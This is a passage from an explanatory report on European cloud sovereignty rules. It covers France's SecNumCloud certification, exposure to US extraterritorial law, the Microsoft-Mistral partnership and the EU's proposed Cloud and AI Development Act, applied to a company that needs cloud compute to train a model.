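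Critics who want Europe to develop its own software are therefore right that local ownership doesn't end the dependence on American software. But local ownership matters a great deal when a supplier is ordered to hand over data, because a supplier that can't log in can't provide it. The example company needs a cloud for only two weeks, so this protection may be worth more to it than the ability to operate for years without American updates.

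### French and European certification

SecNumCloud, a certification from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, treats foreign law as a security risk. Its current version requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24%, and all such shareholders together at most 39%. The provider must also keep foreign suppliers from accessing customers' data.

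SecNumCloud certification makes it harder for a US court to find someone under its authority who can produce the data, but a French certificate can't stop US courts from claiming jurisdiction over an operator. Thales, for example, has a large business in the US, although S3NS is a separate company. The French government therefore overstates the protection when it says, in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, that SecNumCloud ensures operators aren't subject to other countries' extraterritorial laws.

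France applies this definition even when a European company is involved. In July 2026 Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral expanded their partnership and advertised "sovereign" AI for sensitive organisations. Microsoft committed several billion dollars to using some of Mistral's GPUs in Europe. Belfiore (2026) points out in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* that the agreement doesn't meet the French definition.

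The EU has no equivalent in force. Early drafts of its planned cloud security certificate included protection from foreign law, but a 2024 draft dropped this. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for its own cloud purchases that grades providers on several kinds of sovereignty, including ownership, legal exposure and the supply of technology. According to Google's representative, the Commission has since chosen a consortium that includes S3NS for some of its sensitive work, even though S3NS relies on American software.

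On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would create four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that American companies can't satisfy the framework because of the CLOUD Act.

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso expect much less change. They argue that the proposal treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security risk, and that a legal test based on "the preservation of public order" leaves out some public-sector activities. Both assessments could be right if the strictest levels exclude American providers but public bodies rarely have to use those levels.

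The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that several European organisations support the proposal, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in November. Its sovereignty rules concern public purchasing, so the example company could train its model on any cloud unless it wanted to sell the finished service to a public body that required one of the stricter levels.
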